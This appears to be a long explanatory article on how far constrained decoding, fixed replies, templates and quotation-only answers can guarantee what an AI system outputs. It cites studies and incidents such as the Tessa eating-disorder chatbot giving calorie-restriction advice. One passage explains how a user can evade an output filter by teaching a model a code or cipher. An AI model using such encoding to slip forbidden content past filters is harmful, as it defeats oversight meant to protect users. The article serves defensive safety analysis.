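The mask guarantees that some legal ending exists, but that ending may be long, or the model may be unlikely to write it. A model can open one nested list after another, and each step is legal because all the brackets could still close later. OpenAI describes a simpler case in its older "JSON mode", which requires valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between elements, so a model that hasn't been told to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

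Collura and colleagues tested five existing constrained decoders, including Guidance, Outlines and XGrammar, on three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test had 100 tasks, each with its own schema, and allowed 120 tokens per answer. Between 88% and 96% of outputs were readable as JSON, and between 77% and 90% matched the schema. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well without constraints, at 94% and 87%.

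Their own method reached 100% on both measures with all three models. Before generation, it calculates how many tokens each parser state needs to reach a legal end. During generation, it discards any token that would leave too few tokens to reach a legal end. If K tokens remain before the next choice, the state after that choice must be able to finish within K − 1.

In the paper's small example, a string may contain matched brackets, must end with "x", and can be at most three tokens long. After one opening bracket, an ordinary mask would allow a second, but the model would then need two closing brackets and an "x" with only one token left. The new method blocks the second opening bracket. It also tracks several candidate texts at once, and took about 4 seconds per answer with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.6 seconds for XGrammar.

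Collura and colleagues prove that every output their algorithm returns follows the grammar, and that it returns one whenever it can certify in advance that an ending fits. It returns an explicit error, rather than an unfinished record, when it cannot certify this. The proof covers only the grammar, so the perfect schema scores are measurements on 100 tasks rather than guarantees.

A larger token limit did not fully solve the problem for four of the other decoders. The researchers raised it in steps from 512 to 4,096 for these four, leaving out XGrammar. Between 95% and 100% of outputs were then readable as JSON, but only 79% to 93% matched the schema. They attribute the shortfall to masks that contain no information about how far the text is from a legal end.

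Truncation does not explain all the failures. With Llama-3.1-8B and the decoder SynCode at 4,096 tokens, every output parsed as JSON, but only 83% matched the schema. Output that parses is complete, so a mask that enforced the whole schema would have prevented the mismatches. SynCode was more likely enforcing something looser, such as the general grammar of JSON.

Li and colleagues tested their fast mask algorithm on the same set of tasks with both a grammar made from the task's schema and the general grammar of JSON. The schema grammar gave significantly better results with every model. If a commercial product fell back on the general grammar, the failure would be silent unless the developer had arranged for a warning.

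### Why silent failures matter more

A loud failure may lose the shop a sale or leave a customer waiting, but the impossibility claim can still hold. If the service rejects the schema, no refund request goes out. If a request breaks off halfway, the payment software can reject it. In both cases, somebody can find out that the safeguard did not work as planned. A careless program can still lose this advantage, for instance by ignoring the marker that shows a reply is unfinished and repairing the broken record by guesswork.

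A silent failure makes the claim false while the evidence for it still looks good. The deleted refund limit is a silent failure, as are the schemas that XGrammar accepted in 2025 without fully enforcing them. Suppose the decoder has dropped the $500 limit and the model would exceed it in one request out of 10,000. A shop that tests 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no violation. If it then handles 100,000 requests a month, it should expect about ten violations a month. An attacker who learns how to provoke the error could cause many more.

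Vendors' descriptions add to the risk. OpenAI, for example, lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as a benefit of its feature. A shop that follows this advice may remove a check that would expose an otherwise unnoticed failure, such as payment software that rejects any amount above $500. If every refund request must pass that check, the shop can keep its claim even with an under-constrained decoder, but its evidence for premise 3 must then be about the payment software.

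## Permitted text with forbidden meaning

Even if the shop repairs all these faults and its decoder enforces the refund schema exactly, the assistant can still send a permitted request that is wrong. It is much easier for the developer to state the forbidden output exactly (premise 1) and exclude all of it from the permitted set (premise 2) when the rule is about form than when it is about meaning.

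### Form and meaning

A syntactic constraint is a rule about the form of an output that software can check from the characters alone, while a semantic constraint is a rule about what an output means or does. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a ban on the slurs in a given list as an example of a syntactic constraint, and a ban on instructions for illegal activities as an example of a semantic one. The shop's limit of $500 is syntactic, but other things the shop wants to prevent are harder to classify.

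A request to refund $40 on order 1042 is correct if the customer bought that order and it arrived broken, but wrong if the customer mistyped the number and the order belongs to somebody else. The characters are the same in both cases, so no rule about characters alone can separate them. The shop can rebuild the grammar for each conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did for database columns, so that it lists only the logged-in customer's orders. This would block refunds on other people's orders, but the grammar still could not determine which of the customer's own orders arrived broken.

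Suppose the request has a "reason" field for free text. The schema fixes the rest of the record but allows any text in this field, so "item arrived broken" and "we will send you another $800" are both valid. The second sentence has no effect if the payment software ignores the field, but if the shop emails the reason to the customer, it may have promised them another $800.

A grammar can exclude the DELETE command from a database program, but the program can still destroy data by using UPDATE to replace every customer's address with a blank. Banning UPDATE would also prevent legitimate changes, such as correcting a misspelt street name.

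A grammar can admit a different kind of text from what its designer intended. Nagy and colleagues used a grammar for a small programming language in which a function call is written as a row of names. One model wrote an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which parsed as a valid program.

### How often valid records are wrong

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026) measured validity and correctness separately. It tested five open models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting details from a receipt or calling a function. Each model did the tasks under three conditions: without constraints, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. The study measured correctness as content accuracy, which is the share of expected values that the model got right or, for function calls, a score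 for choosing the right functions and supplying the required parameters.

| Model | Valid, no constraint | Valid, XGrammar | Content accuracy, no constraint | Content accuracy, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
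| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The constraint removed every structural failure and many content errors. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The constraint forced them to write the prices as numbers, and they wrote the correct ones.

The constraint did not help when a model had misunderstood the task. One task called for a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without the constraint, and the output was valid because the schema required only one call. The model scored 0.2 on this task. Its average of 0.943 matches that score combined with full marks on the other 13 tasks, so this one task accounts for the largest gap in the study.

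The scoring also missed some failures. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A schema could require two calls and a longer email, but it can't ensure that the email makes sense.

Two of Chavan's models had no gap, but *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found a large one in much bigger models. It tested 21 models on extracting facts from encyclopedia articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answer, and it got every field right in only 46.9% of records. Schema match rates were also a poor guide to which model was more accurate. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B matched the schema more often than GLM-4.7 (98.7% against 96.5%) but got fewer values right (74.7% against 80.4%).

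These figures overstate the errors. Scoring is by exact match, so "United States" in place of "American" counts as wrong, and so does a list with the right items in the wrong order. One sample record includes a sentence of reasoning, which a correct model would seldom word exactly as the reference does. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and stronger models have appeared since. Some of the errors are real, though. In one example, the source supports "country music artist" but the output is "American country music artist", which passes any schema check.

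### No algorithm decides what every program does

If restricting the form of a system's output is not enough, a developer might add a filter that judges its meaning. Glukhov and colleagues describe two theoretical limits on such filters.

One limit applies when the output is a program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

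The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the shop had a perfect checker for programs that erase its customer list. For any program A that has no access to the list, one could write a program B that runs A and then erases the list. B would erase the list exactly when A stops, so checking B would show whether A stops. Since A could be any such program, this would contradict Turing's result. Strictly, Rice's theorem is about the answers a program computes from its inputs, but the same argument applies to an action such as erasing a list.

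Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a checker could in principle run the program until one of these happens. In practice, 2^n is far too many states to run through, even for a small device. Glukhov and colleagues point to antivirus software, which still struggles to recognise malicious programs after decades of work.

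The theorem excludes only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A developer can still use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and block the program whenever it does. This never lets a forbidden program through, although it blocks some harmless ones. The developer can also restrict the system to a language so simple that the question always has a computable answer. Or the shop can give the assistant a database account that has no permission to erase anything, so nobody needs to predict what the program will do.

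The theorem does not undermine the refund limit, because a refund request is two numbers, not a program. It does refute a vendor's claim that a filter recognises every harmful program and passes all others.

### If the reader may know a code

The other limit applies to text of any kind, and it holds even when outputs have a maximum length. It has three premises:

- If a text is forbidden, then any reversible recoding of it is also forbidden when the reader knows how to reverse the recoding.
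- The model can apply any recoding that a user describes.
- The filter judges the output alone, without knowing which recodings the reader can reverse.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that under these premises the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

An assistant for a quiz show might be forbidden to reveal that the answer to tonight's question is Canberra, but permitted to say "The weather is fine". A reversible recoding could swap the texts "The answer is Canberra" and "The weather is fine" and leave all other texts unchanged. If the model applies this recoding, a contestant who knows it learns the answer from the remark about the weather. By the first premise, the remark is then forbidden, although we assumed that it was permitted. The same argument works for every other permitted text, so a filter that forbids anything must forbid everything.

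The proof is valid, and it still applies when outputs are limited in length, because the exchange involves only two short texts. Its premises are easier to question.

Glukhov and colleagues admit that a model may misapply a recoding, and note that models in 2023 often made arithmetic mistakes. They expected tools for running code to remove this obstacle. Models have since become far more capable, so a developer should not rely on them to make such mistakes.

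Setting up the exchange in the proof also requires already knowing that the answer is Canberra. A contestant who doesn't know would need a general recoding, such as moving each letter three places along the alphabet, which turns "Canberra" into "Fdqehuud". A filter that permits only ordinary English would block that word. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result largely doesn't apply when a system is limited to a small set of approved outputs, because a coded message is very unlikely to match one of them by chance. A user may still be able to spread a message over several outputs, however. Permitting free prose offers much less protection, because there are countless natural ways to say something harmless, and the choice among them can carry a message.

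The premise about the reader is the most doubtful. It requires the filter to block any text whose reader might hold a key. By that standard, a newspaper would have to withhold its weather forecast because two readers could have agreed on a code. Ordinary customers have no code, so a shop can reasonably limit its filter to blocking texts that are harmful in their plain meaning, and the theorem does not show that a filter will do this badly.

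A customer who is trying to extract forbidden information, however, can explain a code to the model during the conversation. A filter that reads both sides of the conversation may detect this, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters. They also point out that a user and a capable model could use standard cryptography to agree on a secret key in full view of the filter. The filter could block anything that resembles such an exchange, but this would depend on how well it recognises suspicious text, and the developer would have to measure how often it fails.

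A claim that free text cannot carry a forbidden meaning therefore fails against a determined reader with a capable model. The refund limit still holds because the payment software has no secret key and always treats "500" as 500.

### Decoders that enforce some rules about meaning

Some decoders enforce rules about what a program means. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) notes that most existing methods deal only with syntax, and that judging the meaning of unfinished output requires reasoning under uncertainty. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, the expression "1 + myString" adds a number to a piece of text, which is an error if the program ends there. But the model may write ".length" next, which would make the second term a number and the expression correct.

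Type rules are the most common target, and Biagiola and colleagues point out that type errors cause more compilation failures than grammar errors do. ChopChop, the system by Nagy and colleagues, enforces type rules for a part of TypeScript that includes loops, branches and functions. Among other things, it stops a program from changing a value declared constant. Only 72 of the 809 test tasks could be solved within this part of the language. Three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters each tried the 72 tasks at five temperatures, for 360 attempts per model. With the checks, the number of programs that compiled rose from 214 to 274 for the weakest model and from 308 to 339 for the strongest. The checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds to the about 81 milliseconds that CodeLlama-13B normally needs per token.

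ChopChop can also require that a program be equivalent to a given one. No algorithm can decide equivalence in general, so the developer supplies a list of rewrite rules, such as x + y = y + x, and the decoder permits only programs that these rules can derive from the original. The test used ten short programs in a language of arithmetic, named values and function calls. With a prompt that told the models how to mark off their code, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B produced an equivalent program in 0 of 50 attempts without the constraint and 45 of 50 with it. This method guarantees the program's meaning, but it requires that somebody has already written a correct program.

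In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) describe a video game they built in which a model writes scripts for new abilities while the game is running. They prove that every script the system completes will stop and will run without errors. Rice's theorem does not apply because sLua, the language they designed for the scripts, cannot express arbitrary programs. It has no recursive function calls and no lists that grow, and it limits how many times a loop can repeat. The game's own functions also avoid returning missing values to scripts.

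The system wrote 7.64 tokens per second, compared with 18.89 for the same model without constraints. Some generations never finished because the model got stuck and repeated itself, so the researchers cut these off at 1,500 tokens. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a script does what its description tells the player. The researchers had another model grade this. An unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could correct its errors earned a top grade (90 to 100) 38 times in 80, slightly more often than their system, which earned one 33 times.

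*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) prevents programs written in a part of the C language from dividing by zero, reading a variable before setting it, or following a null pointer (a reference that leads nowhere). If a function receives a number num, the decoder should block "16 / num" unless the program has already ensured that num is not zero. The method attaches rules about values to each part of the grammar (an attribute grammar), translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, and passes them to an automatic solver.

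If the solver runs out of time, the decoder rejects the token in conservative mode, which preserves the guarantee. In speculative mode it accepts the token and relies on a later check to catch any violation. The tests, on 77 programming tasks with CodeLlama-13B, used speculative mode, and between 21.7% and 25.4% of checks reached the five-second limit. The tests measured the overhead of the checks but not how many finished programs obeyed the rules, and the evidence that the method works consists of worked examples. A developer who wanted to claim that all programs obey the rules would have to use conservative mode or withhold any finished program that the solver could not approve.

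Even then, the claim would cover only the three rules. The system has no full model of memory, and the researchers say it cannot enforce robust memory safety. A program could also satisfy all three rules, and every TypeScript type rule, while erasing the shop's customer list.

### Staying close to a safer model

All these methods require somebody to write down what the system may produce. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two models. The aim is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. A filter would normally need a list of the protected passages, but this method needs only a second, "safe" model trained solely on public-domain and openly licensed text.

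Let p_s be the safe model, p_r the more capable "risky" model, and p the combined system. For every prompt x, the method guarantees that

Σ_y p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p_s(y | x) ] ≤ K.

The sum over all possible texts y is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much more likely the system is than the safe model to write a given text, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the texts the system produces. The developer chooses the budget K.

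The software enforces the limit one token at a time. At each step it looks for probabilities as close as possible to the risky model's that do not exceed the budget for that step. The solution is a weighted geometric mean, in which the probability of token v is proportional to

p_s(v)^w · p_r(v)^(1 − w).

The weight w is zero if the risky model is already within the budget, and rises towards 1 as the two models disagree more. The divergences at each step add up to the divergence for the whole text, so the guarantee holds if the budgets for all steps sum to no more than K. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the system starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text the risky model has memorised.

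He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. It closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model while keeping the text nearly as fluent as the risky model's. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation was about 1.1 times slower.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it limits an average. Suppose a protected passage has 200 tokens and the safe model would give each a probability of about one in a thousand, so the whole passage has a probability of about 10^−600. With a budget of 20 bits, the bound still allows the system to reproduce the passage about once in a hundred attempts, because such a rare deviation adds little to the average, even if it is large. He et al. also offer a worst-case version that limits the increase for every text separately. With the same budget,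 no text can become more than about a million times as likely as under the safe model, so the passage remains practically impossible. In their tests, this version produced more fluent but less factually accurate text.

The size of the budget matters just as much. The tests used budgets of 0.1 to 20 units per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 units in total. At 4,000 units, neither version of the bound would exclude the passage in this example.

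The bound also treats each prompt separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that models can satisfy this kind of criterion and still let users copy protected works word for word, through either a series of prompts or one prompt that depends on the work. In one construction, a prompt that contains only the ideas of a work, which copyright does not protect, makes the model reproduce the whole text. The proof uses a training method designed to fail in this way, and Cohen accepts that the criterion may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

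Anchored Decoding cannot support a claim that an output is impossible, because both of its models, and therefore their mixture, give every token a probability above zero. It also depends on finding a model that is safe in the relevant respect. For copyright, a developer can feasibly produce one by leaving the protected books out of the training data. Finding one would be harder for a shop that wanted to prevent unwise promises, since almost any model that can write a polite email can also write one that promises $800.

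### When a rule about form is enough

A rule about the form of an output can replace a rule about its meaning if a fixed program reads the output and the developer knows what that program does with every permitted string. The payment software is such a program. The replacement fails when the reader is a person, who may know a code or take a sentence in a way nobody expected, or another language model, which may treat text in a data field as an instruction.

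Each permitted string must also be acceptable in every situation where the system can send it. A rule can enforce a $500 refund limit by checking the string alone. But whether the refund goes to the right person depends on facts outside the string, so the software has to supply those facts when the rule is applied, for example by listing the customer's own orders. If no program has the facts, such as whether a parcel arrived broken, a rule about the string's form can't replace judgement.

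If the output is a program, either it must be written in a language narrow enough that a checker can always decide whether the program has the relevant property, or the system must block any program the checker cannot decide.

Free text that a person will read meets none of these conditions. The shop could replace the "reason" field with a list of codes, such as "damaged" and "late", and write the customer's email from the code. If the shop keeps the field, it can still claim that no refund request exceeds $500, but it can't claim that the assistant never promises a customer more.

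## Fixed replies and templates

A shop can control what its assistant tells customers by having people write a list of replies in advance and allowing the software to send only those. If the system still uses a model, the model only reads the customer's message and picks a reply. Glukhov and colleagues treat such a closed list as a very strong syntactic constraint because it permits only the listed texts and so excludes many safe sentences.

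A closed list of replies is the strongest restriction on text because a person can read all of it. If a shop's assistant can send only 200 sentences, for example, someone can check each one for unwise promises without needing a general definition of an unwise promise. The list is also simple to enforce. A program can compare every outgoing message with it and withhold any that isn't listed, so customers can't make the assistant send anything else.

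Systems with pre-written replies are often looser than this. Some leave gaps for the software to fill, and others fix only the refusal.

### Templates with slots

A template with slots might read "We have refunded [amount] for order [number]". Glukhov and colleagues give examples for an email assistant, including a notice that [sender] requests a meeting on [date] about [topic]. They argue that a designer can exhaustively check a small set of templates, whatever the slots contain.

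That is true of the fixed words, but the finished message also depends on what can go into the slots. The shop's amount slot takes 501 values, so a reviewer can approve the template for all of them. A topic slot that accepts any text could hold a promise of $800. Glukhov and colleagues partly avoid this problem by storing the slot contents separately, so that a program which needs only the template never sees them, but this does not protect a customer who reads the finished message.

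What fills the slot also matters. The customer sees the correct amount if the payment software copies it from its record of a completed refund. An amount supplied by the model may be wrong even if it is a permitted number.

### A fixed refusal behind a classifier

Many safety filters use a guardian model, a classifier that reads the user's message and labels it safe or harmful. If the label is "harmful", the system sends a pre-written refusal. Otherwise the main model answers. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this hard gating. They propose instead adding the guardian's warning to the prompt and letting the main model respond.

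To compare the safety of the two designs, they define refusal-constrained decoding. Let x be the user's message, x̃ the same message with the warning attached, Y the output and ρ the fixed refusal. The decoder must satisfy

Pr(Y = ρ | x̃) = 1 whenever the guardian labels x harmful.

The advisory system then provably produces every output with the same probability as the hard gate, so the two are equally risky. Both systems pass a message to the same main model if the guardian labels it safe, and send the refusal if the guardian labels it harmful.

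The theorem doesn't show that either system is safe. Both use the same guardian, so a harmful message that the guardian mislabels as safe reaches the main model in both, without affecting the comparison. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. Suppose the guardian misses a share α of harmful messages and the main model gives a forbidden answer to a share m of those it receives. The system gives a forbidden answer to a share αm of all harmful messages, which is zero only if α or m is zero.

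In tests on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless messages, no guardian came close to zero errors. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 3.9% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 42.9% of the harmless ones. WildGuard missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 8.3%. The main model might refuse some of the missed messages, but that depends on its training. Such a system therefore can't support an impossibility claim, even though its refusal has fixed wording.

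Huang and colleagues also suggest that the decoder needs to force only one key token of the refusal and can then let the model write freely. This is too weak, because a reply can begin with "Sorry" and continue "for the delay, your $800 is on its way". The theorem holds only if the decoder forces the whole refusal.

### When an approved sentence is the wrong reply

A closed list limits the damage from a classifier's mistakes, because the worst the classifier can do is pick the wrong approved sentence. That mistake can still be serious, because a reply takes its meaning from the question. Suppose the shop's list includes "Yes, that's right", which no reviewer would find objectionable. If a customer asks, "So you'll send me another $800?" and the assistant picks that reply, the shop has made the promise it wanted to rule out.

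*2.3.1 Safety*, part of an online review of mental health technology, describes how the BBC reporter Geoff White tested two mental health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, in 2018 with messages from an imagined child. When a message said that a 12-year-old was being forced to have sex, Woebot replied that this showed "how much you care about connection" and called that "really kind of beautiful". That reply might have suited someone upset about a quarrel with a friend. When the tester added that they were scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help.

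The Children's Commissioner for England said the flaws made the apps unfit for children. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Touchkin, which makes Wysa, also promised an update but said it could ensure that Wysa did not increase the risk of self-harm "even when it misclassifies user responses". That claim would require every reply to be safe after every possible message.

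The designers of Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder, found that fixed replies are hard to write. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes their review of conversations with 2,409 users. When Tessa asked users to name a small goal for healthy eating, one answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back". The designers changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question. The new wording no longer praised the answer, but it still ignored a warning sign. A neutral reply may be safe after almost any message and still be a bad response to an emergency.

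BBC Science Focus's *Rise of the therapy chatbots* warns that pre-scripted answers can easily harm vulnerable people, although it adds that nobody can predict exactly what a generative chatbot will say. A reviewer can read every sentence of a script in advance, but needs to approve each reply together with the message it answers.

### How much there is to check

If users can type anything, there are far too many possible pairs of user message and reply to review. Even without considering user messages, the number of reply sequences soon becomes unmanageable. A list of 200 replies gives 200² = 40,000 possible sequences of two replies and 200³ = 8,000,000 of three. Sequences need review because individually harmless replies can combine into a harmful message, a problem that also affects menus of safe phrases in children's games.

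Chan and colleagues report that their reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines of conversation in at most two hours. At 2,500 lines an hour, reading all the pairs would take 32 hours and reading all the triples would take 9,600 hours, or almost five years of full-time work. These estimates don't include the time needed to read the users' messages in between.

A fixed order of conversation reduces the number of possible combinations of replies. Tessa's program had an introduction and eight sessions in a set order, which ruled out most combinations. The designers also relied on sampling real conversations, which took up to 60 hours over six months. After many corrections, they reviewed another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. This is good evidence that the script had improved, but the reviewers used their own judgement rather than a common scoring rule, and nobody measured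 how closely they agreed.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that a developer could check completely. Users may send only approved input templates, and the model always gives the same output to the same input. The developer can then run the model once on each input, store the answers in a table and remove the model, so users have no model to manipulate. If a shop offers 50 buttons and each has one reply, a reviewer has to approve 50 pairs of button and reply. If the reply depends on the customer's last three choices, there are 50³ = 125,000 cases. Slots in the templates add more cases, unless their contents don't affect whether the reply is acceptable.

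Glukhov and colleagues concede that such a table would be far less useful than a language model. It would suit a shop whose customers ask a few standard questions, but not a service whose users need to explain what is wrong. The reviewer also can't tell from the table who is pressing the button, and advice that is harmless to one person may harm another.

### What happened to Tessa

Even a complete check covers only the version checked (premise 6). In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its helpline and promoted the chatbot Tessa, whose development it had funded. The helpline had served nearly 70,000 people the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who led the design team, said in the same report that Tessa had a limited set of possible responses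 and so "can't go off the rails". In a Motherboard article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a NEDA spokesperson also called Tessa "rule-based" and said it was not ChatGPT.

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company that operated the eating disorders chatbot Tessa, changed its software in 2022. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could then write new replies and was no longer limited to fixed ones.

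In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had experienced an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included resources for healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Maxwell pointed out that such advice might sound harmless to most people but can fuel an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

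Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Either way, the people vouching for the script were describing software that had since changed, and the evidence that Tessa worked was also out of date. WHYY reports a small study in which college students who used the scripted program became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group did. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that nobody can assume such results still hold after an upgrade.

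Sharp and colleagues also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cite its inappropriate replies as evidence. The original program used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative, and Chan and colleagues call it a hybrid. But an algorithm that only chooses among prewritten replies cannot produce new ones, and Chan and colleagues show that the script itself contained praise that did not fit users' messages.

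Cass's wider platform added modules that the program's designers had not written, including one for crises. When a user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself", that module asked whether she had thought about taking her life. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks. Rauws said that this text was pre-scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. A developer who claims that people approved every reply therefore needs a record of who approved each one.

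A program outside the chatbot could have checked each outgoing message against the approved list. After the upgrade, it would have blocked every newly written answer, and NEDA would probably have learned of the change from the blocked messages instead of from Maxwell.

### Scripted and generative health chatbots since 2025

Some developers still choose scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, a 2025 trial, tested a rule-based chatbot that offers a 30-minute session to people awaiting treatment for an eating disorder. In 2026, *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reported high user satisfaction with another rule-based chatbot. Satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, since a few dangerous replies would barely affect it.

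Others have moved to generative models. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Tessa's designers, later developed Therabot. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records his account of the work. Early versions trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective answers, so his team had experts write the training examples. Therabot then improved symptoms in a randomised trial. The experts' examples shaped what the model was likely to write, but nobody approved each reply in advance.

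FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) notes that generative products can give "unbounded outputs for a set of inputs". At that time the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. An approved script alone is not enough under its existing rules for non-AI treatments, which require software validation, a hazard analysis and clinical trials. At a November 2025 meeting, researchers from MIT argued that a single review cannot cover generative tools that change constantly. Slingshot AI, which sells a generative wellness app, replied that current rules were adequate for low-risk products like its own.

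Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) rated the consumer version of Wysa "Unacceptable" for teenagers. In its tests, a user who had triggered the crisis response could select "You misunderstood", and the app would change the subject without checking further. The assessment did not separate Wysa's scripted replies from its generated ones, so it can't show which design is safer.

Sonar, a service for schools, received a much better rating. Its AI suggests replies, but a trained coach judges each one against the message it answers and decides what to send. When testers simulated crises, staff phoned the child's emergency contact within 15 minutes. Each coach handles about 15 active conversations on average and sometimes 30 or more in an hour. Common Sense Media warns that coaches may come to approve the AI's suggestions without enough thought.

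## Answers limited to retrieved or quoted text

A retrieval-only answer can contain only text or citations taken from a given collection of documents. A shop may have its assistant answer this way from product manuals and the returns policy, because no list of approved replies covers every question customers ask. If the restriction works, the assistant can't invent a policy, because it can only show text that is already in the collection.

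Most products that advertise answers based on documents do not restrict the model to text from those documents. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the question, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer in its own words. Nothing forces the model to use the passages or to report them correctly.

### Four claims about a sourced answer

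Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the assistant replies, "You will have the money by Friday. Our returns policy states, 'We send refunds within five days.'" Someone who vouches for this reply could be making any of four claims.

1. *The source exists.* The collection contains a returns policy.
2. *The quotation is word for word.* The policy contains exactly that sentence.
3. *The source supports the statement.* Here it does not, because the policy says when the shop sends the money, and the bank may take longer to credit it.
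4. *The answer as a whole is true and not misleading.* Even a correct account of the five-day rule would mislead a customer who had bought a sale item if the next paragraph excluded sale items from refunds.

By comparing characters, a program can check that a source exists and that a quotation is exact, so a mechanism can guarantee both. Whether the quotation supports the answer and whether the answer is true depend on meaning, and none of the mechanisms below guarantees either.

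### Copying passages by identifier

The simplest way to guarantee an exact quotation is to keep the model from writing it:

1. Software divides the documents into passages and gives each one an identifier.
2. The model reads the question and the passages, and names the identifiers of those it wants to quote.
3. Ordinary software looks up each identifier and copies in the stored text. If an identifier doesn't exist, the software reports an error.

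When a model's answers are limited to retrieved or quoted text, it may choose the wrong passage, but it can't change the wording. The software developer Simon Willison describes a version of this method that Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting.

Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers, describes a commercial version. The service splits documents into sentences, Claude uses a standard format to mark the sentences it cites, and software converts each mark into the stored text and its position. The May 2026 version of the guide described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version omits that sentence but describes the same method.

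The guarantee doesn't cover the sentences that Claude writes around the quotations. A sentence may have no citation, even when a developer asks for a source for every fact. A prompt that asks for only JSON may produce few citations or none. A developer who wants to show only sourced text therefore needs a separate program that removes everything else. With a PDF file, the quotation matches the text that software extracted from the file, which may differ from the printed page. Claude can't cite images, or scanned pages with no extractable text.

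### Restricting the model to strings in an index

The model can also write the quotation itself, using a mask that allows only tokens that continue some string in the collection. Suppose the collection consists of "Refunds take five days" and "Refunds need a receipt". After "Refunds", the mask allows only "take" and "need". After "Refunds take", it allows only "five", so the model can't write "Refunds take two days".

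Searching a large collection before every token would be slow, so *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) uses a compressed index called an FM-index. To build one, software lists every rotation of the text (each version made by moving some of the beginning to the end), sorts the rotations alphabetically, and stores the first and last columns of the sorted list in compact form. All rotations that begin with a given string are next to each other, so the software can look up the neighbouring tokens without rereading the collection. According to *From RAG to RICHES* (2024), the lookup time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, not that of the collection. *LegalSearchLM* (2025) uses the same kind of index to find court cases. Its model generates phrases it predicts will appear in a relevant case, and the index ensures that each phrase occurs in at least one document.

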